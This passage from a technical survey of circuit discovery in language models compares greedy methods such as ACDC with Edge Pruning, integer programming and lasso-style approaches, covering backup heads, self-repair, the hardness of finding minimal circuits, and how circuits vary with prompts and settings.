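In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, name mover heads raise the logit of the correct name, while a few negative name mover heads lower it. Conmy and colleagues' main ACDC run on IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, missed the negative heads. A run at 0.00398 recovered them, but it kept 443 edges and included several heads that aren't in the hand-made circuit. When the search maximised the logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so this search tends to discard it.

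Negative heads resemble suppressor variables in that their usefulness depends on another component. This analogy is not a published result, and it is imperfect because a negative head makes the model worse at the task, whereas a suppressor variable improves the prediction of y. Keeping the head improves the fit only if the aim is to match the model's whole output, including its errors.

Cancellation can involve many heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on IOI, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average. Patching only the 26 heads in the hand-made circuit lowered it more. With those 26 patched, the other 118 must on balance work against the right answer, even though leaving them out of the circuit implies that they are irrelevant.

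### Small losses that add up

The IOI run at a threshold of 0.00398 removed 32,480 of 32,923 edges. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but it doesn't limit the total, which could in principle have reached 32,480 × 0.00398, or about 129 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A circuit with that divergence would give practically no probability to the tokens that are likely under the model.

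Real runs stay far below this limit. One reason is that removing the edges into a node that is already cut off costs nothing, and another is that some removals lower the divergence. Conmy and colleagues report the final figures for a four-layer model that completes Python documentation:

| Threshold | Edges kept (of 1,377) | Upper limit on the divergence | Final divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
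| 0.095 | 34 | 128 | 1.2 |

The limits are 17 and 106 times the actual values. But the final divergences are 66 and 13 times the thresholds, so a low threshold does not guarantee a faithful circuit. In the 34-edge circuit, the correct variable name's logit was on average 1.7 below the wrong names' logits, while in the full model it was 0.48 above them. The greedy search is not the only cause, because the hand-made 37-edge circuit did about as badly, with a divergence of 1.1 and a logit difference of −1.6.

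An analyst can check for the same build-up in a regression by comparing the final model with the full one in a single F-test. Circuit researchers could similarly set a limit on the total divergence and stop removing edges once they reach it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy occurs in trained language models as well as in toy gates. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference on IOI fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

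*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of response in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. The paper calls this surprising because it protects the network against damage that never occurs in normal use. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe theoretical work that may explain it, in which gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components when the training data are hierarchical.

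Such self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. Many heads in the later layers had some kind of backup, but removing one of these heads still changed the logits slightly but noticeably. Real redundancy is therefore seldom a perfect OR gate, and a search with a low enough threshold may keep components that it would remove in the toy example.

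Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across six Pythia models on IOI. In each model they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the logit difference fell (a negative number means it rose). They repeated the test with the main responding heads held at their clean outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate.

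| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, and the largest compensated for about a third of it. Negative heads account for much of the difference. They suppress the name that the retrieval heads supply, so when that signal weakens they suppress less, and the right answer recovers some of its lead. On undamaged runs, they subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

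Most circuit research uses small models such as GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Results on IOI suggest that patching one component at a time may mislead more in these models than in larger ones. But larger models spread the compensation across more heads. Gupta and colleagues found that covering 90% of the positive response took one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model, which would make a complete list of backups much harder to compile.

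Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They changed an upstream component by degrees, from its clean value (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite prompt (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight. It always opposes the upstream signal, so removing that signal simply ends the opposition. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 candidate units had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The 68 of 81 is not an estimate for whole networks, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that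 the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

If they are right, many backups are more like the cancelling pair than the OR gate, and a search should be able to detect them before it removes anything. The evidence from Gong and colleagues is mixed. Without first removing the name movers, they tested how well various scores separated the eight IOI backups from the other heads, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best attribution score reached only 0.665, while co-activation, which looks for heads that are active together, reached 0.93. But they also removed the name movers together with the eight heads that co-activation ranked highest, and the effect was no closer to that of removing the documented backups than when they removed random heads instead.

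Chen and colleagues tried to count the gates in GPT-2 Small. They built one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising, then classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and shared edges as additive. With ACDC, the three classes were nearly equal in size. The AND and OR classes had to be similar in size because the two circuits were. The overlap is more informative, since the circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges. Some of the unshared edges may have fallen just below the cutoff in one direction, but removal tests broadly supported the labels. Removing one OR edge had little effect, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. The OR edges into a given component mostly came from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads back each other up.

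Other evidence suggests that complete duplicate circuits are rare. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the edges of a circuit for animacy (whether something is alive) and ran EAP-IG on what was left. In all four models, the best replacement circuit had a faithfulness close to zero. The paper notes that redundancy could still be spread over many edges. The test also misses any backup that depends on a removed edge, such as the edge from the token input to the first MLP. A network could therefore have backup heads like those in IOI even if the test found no replacement circuit.

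### Repairing a one-step search

The simplest repair is to run the search again on its own output. In the cancelling example with a threshold of 0.05, a second pass would remove the unneeded component that the first pass kept. At a threshold of 0.01, further passes change nothing, because the effect of removing any single component still exceeds the threshold. Repeated removal also cannot restore an OR gate's missing input.

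The search could borrow an add-back step from Efroymson's stepwise procedure, retesting removed edges and restoring those that lower the divergence enough. This would correct removals that later removals have made harmful, but it wouldn't repair the OR gate, because adding x changes nothing while y is in the circuit. To detect x's effect, the search has to test x with y removed.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, asks this question. A researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter, and the method gives every other component u the score

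size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact.

In the OR gate, if S contains only y, then x has no effect while y is present and an effect of 1 once y is removed, so x scores 1. A component that has no effect in either case scores 0. The method doesn't test combinations, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. On IOI, with the three name movers as S, the score identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC averaged only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right components.

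Gong and colleagues then added the eight top-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers, and the gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the backups that earlier researchers had documented gave a gap of 0.30, and adding random heads gave 0.50. A cruder ranking, which used only effect size after the removal, was much worse at identifying the backups, yet adding the heads it ranked highest shrank the gap to 0.18. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

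The method worked less well outside this familiar circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the average rank correlation between the scores and the amount of repair each head performed was only 0.12. On induction in eight other models, the heads it chose always completed the circuit better than random heads, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

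Another option is to run ACDC in several random orders and combine the circuits. With a two-input OR gate, ACDC keeps each input in half of the runs on average, so five runs have a 94% chance of finding both. With a ten-input OR gate, ACDC keeps only the last input tested, so each input appears in about a tenth of the runs. Taking every edge that any run kept would eventually recover all ten, but would also include the edges that each run kept by mistake. A majority vote would discard all ten. Random orders don't help with a cancelling pair if removing either member alone raises the metric by more than the threshold, because ACDC then keeps both in any order.

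Chen and colleagues' version of ACDC instead patches each edge in both directions, noising and denoising, and removes the edge only if the sum of the two rises in KL divergence is below the threshold. Noising one input to an OR gate has no effect on the clean run, but denoising it has a large effect on the corrupted run, so the search keeps both inputs. For an AND gate, noising alone is enough to keep both inputs. The extra run roughly doubles the computation.

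They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task. Removing a two-way circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a one-way circuit of the same size, which suggests that the two-way circuit had captured more of the redundant parts. Two-way search also gave somewhat more consistent circuits across runs. On Greater-Than, the average number of edges that differed between two 1,000-edge circuits from different runs fell by about 24 for ACDC and 98 for Edge Pruning. The gain for ACDC is modest, so order-dependent choices among OR edges may affect only a small part of a large circuit.

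Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as expected from the theory, because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. It improved clearly for EAP, which otherwise tends to miss both inputs. Chen and colleagues accept that it is hard to show their circuits are better without a general gain in faithfulness, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Finding the backups matters most to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, since disabling a circuit that omits them would leave them running.

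Patching in both directions doesn't solve cancellation either. Taking either member of a cancelling pair out of a clean run shifts the output, and so does putting it into a corrupted run, so both members look important in both tests. Showing that the pair is dispensable requires removing both members together, and testing every pair of edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small would take about 542 million tests.

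## How close greedy circuits come to the smallest faithful circuit

Testing every pair of edges would still miss groups of three or more that can be removed from a circuit only together. Nobody knows how large the smallest faithful circuit is for a network like GPT-2 Small, so researchers have instead worked out what a greedy search can guarantee and compared its circuits with those of methods that choose all the edges at once.

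### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Given a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful, such as a limit on its KL divergence, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses of "minimal":

- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful.
- A locally minimal circuit would become unfaithful if it lost any single component.
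- A subset-minimal circuit would become unfaithful if it lost any group of components, so it contains no smaller faithful circuit.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the graph.

Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Removing a node sets it to zero, and a circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ for every input.

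The full graph is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, since removing v₁ breaks it and removing v₆ doesn't change the output. Without v₆, the other five nodes form a locally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues list this circuit as only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of its nodes changes the output. The five-node circuit isn't subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't change the output. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither node is enough alone. The only cardinally minimal circuit is {v₁}.

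Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful. Eight of these leave out v₆, and all eight are locally minimal. One has a single node, four have two, two have three, and one has five. A search that removes one node at a time, whatever order it tries them in, ends at the five-node circuit, which is five times the size of the smallest, because v₆ is the only node it can remove.

### What each greedy search guarantees

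Hadad and colleagues analyse three greedy searches. The first makes a single pass, testing each component once and removing it if the remaining circuit is still faithful. This is close to ACDC, except that the test limits the total loss of faithfulness rather than the loss added by each removal. The second repeats the pass until no single component can be removed.

The third is a binary search, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced earlier. It puts the components in a fixed order and tries removing the first half. If the rest is faithful, the search keeps them out and tries removing half of what remains as well. Otherwise it tries a smaller block. It stops when it finds a point in the order where removing everything up to that point leaves a faithful circuit but removing one more component does not.

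| Search | Checks for n components | Checks for 32,923 edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 16 | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Single pass | n | 32,923 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | at most 542 million | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

The guarantee for a single pass is weak because a component it keeps can become unnecessary after later removals, so the circuit it returns may not even be quasi-minimal. Repeated passes correct this, and they require the 542 million checks only if every pass removes just one edge. If the second pass removes nothing, the search stops after fewer than 66,000 checks.

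None of the three searches guarantees a subset-minimal circuit, and the one with the strongest guarantee doesn't always return the smallest circuit. Suppose the binary search takes the XOR nodes in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁. It first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which leaves a faithful circuit. Removing v₃ as well fails, so it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks. Because it removed a block, it eliminated a cancelling pair that both of the other searches have to keep. But in the reverse order, it removes nothing and returns all six nodes. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues found that binary search was the fastest method but gave larger circuits than a single pass.

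### When a single pass is enough

A single pass returns a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. To see why, suppose the search returns a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′, and take a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the working graph without c still contained all of C′. That graph was therefore faithful by monotonicity, so the search would have removed c. But c is in C, so C′ can't exist.

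Ordinary faithfulness tests aren't monotonic, since adding one member of a cancelling pair can make a faithful circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the test stricter. The circuit has to match the full model on every input in a region, whatever values the removed components take, as long as inputs from that region or a larger one could produce those values. Restoring a removed component then can't make the circuit fail, because the test already covered the component's clean value. The proof also assumes that the allowed values include any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region.

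The XOR network shows why the last condition matters. Suppose removed nodes take their values from another input instead of being set to zero. If they all use the same input, {v₁} is faithful, because v₂ still cancels v₃ and v₄ still cancels v₅. Adding v₃, v₄ and v₅ to this circuit makes it unfaithful, because v₂ may then differ from v₃. If each removed node can use a different input, a circuit passes only if it contains all of v₁ to v₅. The test is then monotonic, and the five-node circuit that greedy removal returns is the smallest one that passes.

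The search is no better than before, but the stricter test counts the cancelling nodes as necessary. That suits a researcher who wants a circuit to describe everything the network does. For real networks the test may be too strict, because a later component's activation depends on earlier ones, so many mixtures of activations would never occur in normal use.

### Proving that a circuit is the smallest

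With a monotonic test, blocking sets can sometimes be used to prove that no smaller faithful circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. Suppose a behaviour needs component a and at least one of b and c. Removing a breaks the behaviour, as does removing both b and c, so {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each, so the smallest faithful circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}.

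Hadad and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set, is a cardinally minimal circuit. Their algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set. After each size, it uses a solver to find a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. If that set passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest faithful circuit; otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of that circuit.

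They tried these methods on four small vision networks with between 8 and 72 components, using software that proves statements about a network over a continuous range of inputs. The digit network has 34 neurons, and a circuit counted as faithful if its logit for the correct digit was within 2 of the full model's. A single pass that checked this on only three sample images produced circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed faithful under every slight change to the pixels. When the pass had to prove faithfulness for all such changes, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, so the first circuits were smaller partly because their test was more lenient. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for the sampled test.

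In another experiment, on 50 digit images, the hitting sets gave lower bounds on circuit size. In some runs the single greedy pass met the bound exactly, so it had found the smallest possible circuit. But the method won't soon give such proofs for language models. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, while GPT-2 Small has about 6 trillion groups of three edges. Current verification software also can't handle large transformers.

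### Hardness results

The same difficulty arises in regression, where choosing the k predictors that best fit y is NP-hard. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) attributes this result to Natarajan's 1995 paper. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Natarajan also proved a bound on how many predictors a greedy method needs to reach a given error, compared with the fewest possible.

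Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, with each neuron as a component. The basic problem is whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed circuit is easy to check. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists think is harder still. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty.

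Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Unless standard conjectures are wrong, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can a fast algorithm guarantee a circuit within whatever percentage of the smallest the user chooses, even if it may run longer for smaller percentages. The same holds for the activation-patching version, where the task is to find a few neurons whose patched activations produce a chosen output.

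Two related problems are easier. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only polynomial time. It is also feasible to check whether a network can lose any k members of a suspected backup group without changing its output, if the group is small. For the three main name movers and eight backup heads in the IOI circuit, there are at most 2,048 combinations to test on each input. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size.

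Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain ACDC's mixed record. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many superfluous components. This explanation fits the evidence, but hardness results concern the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, and GPT-2 Small may not be one of them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also note that programmers could translate the single-input problems into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

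### The submodularity ratio

For forward selection in regression, there is a guarantee that depends on the data at hand. Let f(S) be R², the share of the variance of y that the predictors in S explain. Das and Kempe define the submodularity ratio as

γ = minimum over L and S of [sum over x in S of (f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L))] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

L is any subset of the predictors that forward selection chose, and S is any set of up to k others. The numerator is the sum of what each member of S contributes when added to L separately, and the denominator is what they contribute when added together. If γ is at least 1, predictors have diminishing returns (submodularity). A small γ means that some predictors are far more useful together than separately.

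If OPT is the highest R² that any k predictors can achieve, forward selection achieves at least

(1 − e^(−γ)) · OPT.

Adding the whole optimal set would close the gap between the current R² and OPT, so its members' separate contributions must add up to at least γ times that gap. The set has at most k members, so the best one closes at least γ/k of the gap, and forward selection does at least as well at each step. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − γ/k)^k ≤ e^(−γ) of OPT. Forward selection is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible R² for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

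Earlier guarantees were weakest for highly correlated predictors, although greedy methods often did well on such data. In Das and Kempe's experiments, γ was much larger than the quantities used in the older bounds, which helps explain that success.

They also analysed marginal screening, which here takes the k predictors with the highest individual scores. It is guaranteed to achieve at least γ/λ of OPT, where γ is computed with L empty and λ is the largest eigenvalue of any k predictors' correlation matrix. The value of λ ranges from 1 for uncorrelated predictors to k for identical ones, so redundancy weakens the guarantee. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical and each explains 50% of the variance, while x₃ is independent of both and explains 40%. With k = 2, marginal screening picks x₁ and x₂, which together explain little more than 50%. Forward selection picks x₁ or x₂ and then x₃, and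 explains 90%.

An AND gate reduces the forward-selection guarantee to 0% of the optimum. Let f be the share of the output that a circuit restores. Each input to the gate restores nothing by itself, but the two together restore everything, so γ = 0. Greedy search can do almost as badly as the guarantee allows. If two other components each restore 1% of the output, a forward search for two components picks them and restores 2%, while the gate's two inputs would have restored 100%.

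Greedy search can succeed even when the ratio is low. In the earlier suppressor example, where x₁ = y + 10x₂, γ is at most about 0.01, so the guarantee is only about 1%. Forward selection would still fit y perfectly if the analyst set it to take exactly two predictors. It fails there only when a significance threshold stops it too early.

The theorem is about regression and applies to circuits only by analogy. Its proof requires that adding a predictor never lowers R², but adding an edge can make a circuit less faithful. The theorem also doesn't cover searches that remove edges, such as ACDC, which handles AND gates well.

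### Integer programming against greedy construction

The competition entry from Nikankin and colleagues allows a direct test of greedy construction, because it keeps the edge scores fixed and changes only the way of choosing edges. Let a(e) be the EAP-IG score of edge e, and let x(e) be 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not. The integer program maximises

sum over all edges e of a(e) · x(e), subject to sum of x(e) ≤ k.

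Further constraints keep the circuit connected. Every node in the circuit except the token input must have at least one selected incoming edge, and every node except the logits must have at least one selected outgoing edge. Since the graph has no loops, every selected edge then lies on a path from the input to the logits. A solver finds the best set of edges under these constraints, and greedy construction can miss that set.

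These are the results on MIB's validation prompts, before the team added its other improvements. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer program | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.35 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
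| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The integer program did better than greedy construction in three of six cases on CMD and in two of six on CPR, but its average was very slightly worse on both. Nikankin and colleagues report that in early experiments it reached significantly higher total scores than greedy construction, which is what it optimizes for, without a comparable gain in faithfulness. They conclude that even the best attribution scores differ from the true importance of the edges, and that integer programming might help more with better scores.

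Accurate scores might not be enough, because the program adds them up as if each edge's effect were independent of the others. Removing either input to an AND gate eliminates the whole output, so both inputs should get a high score. A circuit with only one of them gets half their combined score but restores none of the output.

When circuits are built from edge scores, greedy selection seems to add little error, and most of it comes from the scores themselves. The integer program is slow when there are many edges, so the team tested only three of the benchmark's four models. These results don't apply to ACDC, which doesn't use a fixed list of scores.

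### Edge Pruning against ACDC

A fairer test for ACDC is a comparison with Edge Pruning, which also seeks a low KL divergence with few edges but adjusts all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). The method keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1, which sets the blend of clean and corrupted activations that the receiving node gets. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks to lower the KL divergence, while a penalty pushes the circuit towards a chosen size. The method adds random noise during training in a way that drives most masks to exactly 0 or 1, and it rounds the rest at the end. Because all the masks change together, an edge's gradient depends on the current state of the others, and an edge that has nearly been removed can come back.

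Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small, using separate prompts to find and test the circuits. On IOI with a single template and on a task of choosing "he" or "she", the methods were similarly faithful for larger circuits, and Edge Pruning was slightly better for small ones. It was clearly better on Greater-Than and on a version of IOI with 30 templates, where its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%.

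ACDC's circuit was at least 2.65 times as large as it needed to be for that level of faithfulness, which is the clearest measurement of how far a greedy circuit can be from the smallest. The true ratio may be higher, because Edge Pruning uses gradient descent, which can also get stuck in a local optimum and miss the smallest circuit.

They also compared the methods on 30-template IOI with the circuit size fixed at 3.4% of the edges:

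| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69. With 400 prompts, ACDC reduced its divergence only to 0.88 and took more than eleven hours. EAP was by far the fastest on a small set of prompts, but its circuits were very unfaithful. The comparison didn't include EAP-IG, so it compares Edge Pruning with the methods of 2023, not with the best use of gradients.

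Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small. It found a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. ACDC would have needed 3.87 million trial removals for one pass, but Edge Pruning still required 32 high-end GPUs. No other method ran on that model, so there is no way to tell how close the circuit was to the smallest faithful one.

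Later results favor joint training less consistently. According to Nikankin and colleagues, EAP-IG with greedy construction had the best scores for most models and tasks when MIB appeared in 2025. This may be partly because MIB measures faithfulness by logit difference, while Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks on KL divergence. Matryoshka Attribution, which later led on CPR, also trains jointly, adjusting all its scores together. Joint training has a good record, but the ranking of methods depends heavily on the measure used.

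### Better search and noisy data

In regression, even an exact search can lose to a simpler method. The simulations by Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, which found little difference between forward selection and best subset selection, also included the lasso. The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

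RSS + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients),

where λ is now a penalty that the analyst sets. The penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero and makes some of them exactly zero. When the signal was strong compared with the noise, best subset selection generally predicted better than the lasso. When the signal was weak, the lasso did better. A simplified "relaxed" lasso, which undoes some of the shrinkage, did about as well as the better of the two in both situations.

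Best subset selection does poorly on noisy data because it compares every possible subset, which gives it many chances to fit accidental patterns, and it doesn't shrink the coefficients afterwards. The subset that fits the sample best may not be the best for new data.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies the lasso to circuits. It presents CircuitLasso as an alternative to intervention-based methods such as EAP-IG, and shows that which of the two needs less compute depends on how many places in the model the researcher includes. Without interventions, though, correlated variables can mislead a circuit search, just as they can mislead a regression.

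Bhaskar and colleagues' figures for IOI give little sign that a more thorough circuit search overfits the prompts, though the regression result suggests it could. Edge Pruning trained tens of thousands of masks on 200 prompts and reached a KL divergence of 0.25, which fell only to 0.20 with 100,000 prompts. EAP's circuits didn't improve with more prompts, so their main fault was probably the linear approximation rather than sampling error. If so, neither more data nor a better search over the same scores would fix it.

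## How circuits change with the prompts and the settings

The circuits Edge Pruning found with 200 prompts were almost as faithful as those it found with 100,000, but they may have contained different edges. Anyone who uses a circuit to explain a model therefore needs to know whether another batch of prompts or another setting would have produced a different circuit.

### Breiman's account of instability

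Leo Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the model it returns. Subset selection is unstable because it either keeps a predictor or drops it, so a small change in the data can switch a coefficient between zero and its full value. Ridge regression shrinks every coefficient and drops none, so the same change shifts its coefficients only slightly.

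Circuit searches use the same kind of keep-or-drop rule. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge. Over all possible prompts, edge A has an average score of 0.101 and edge B has 0.099. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. In a sample of 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.005, larger than the 0.002 gap between the edges. If the errors are independent, the search picks A in 61% of samples and B in 39%, and two samples lead to the same choice only about 52% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it picks A in 99.8% of samples.

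If hundreds of edges lie near the cutoff, many can switch between kept and removed at once. In ACDC, one switch can also cause others, because each test depends on the earlier removals. Methods that score every edge only once are less prone to this, though if they build the circuit greedily, losing one edge can still remove a whole branch.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change in practice. They treat an edge's importance as an average over a population of clean and corrupted prompts, and researchers can only estimate that average from a sample. They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They scored edges with EAP, EAP-IG and close variants, and did not test ACDC.

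To separate real variation from approximation error, they also patched the edges of GPT-2 Small one at a time on individual prompts from IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's true effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. The standard deviation of its EAP scores often exceeded their mean, so the approximation adds noise.

Neither figure by itself makes the average unreliable. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean, as in the example of A and B, gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. An error that size matters only for edges near the cutoff. But if the standard deviation equals the mean, the search needs four times as many prompts to choose between A and B as reliably.

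Méloux and colleagues then reran the whole search on three kinds of altered data. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset at random with replacement, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and missed others. They also generated new datasets, and they paraphrased the prompts for two of the three tasks. These are the mean Jaccard indices between pairs of EAP-IG circuits:

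| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
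| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The Jaccard index is usually lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common. If the circuits are the same size and share a fraction s of their edges, the index is s/(2 − s). An index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.79 or 0.80 means that they share about 88% or 89%.

The perfect score for GPT-2 Small on agreement is uninformative because that circuit had only one edge. Without that score, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. At that value, two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their edges.

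New datasets gave more similar circuits than bootstrap datasets did, which is surprising because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but something else probably differed between the conditions, such as the number of prompts.

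For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Because these bootstrap circuits match the model so poorly, their instability is weak evidence that faithful circuits are unstable too. GPT-2 Small on IOI is a better test because its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their index of 0.67 corresponds to sharing 80% of their edges.

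### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the scoring formula, how scores were combined across prompts, and the replacement activations used outside the circuit. They compared each result with the median circuit for the task. The lowest Jaccard index for Llama Instruct was 0.071, on IOI, between EAP-IG and a variant that averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted prompts. These circuits had six and nine edges, so this index means they shared one.

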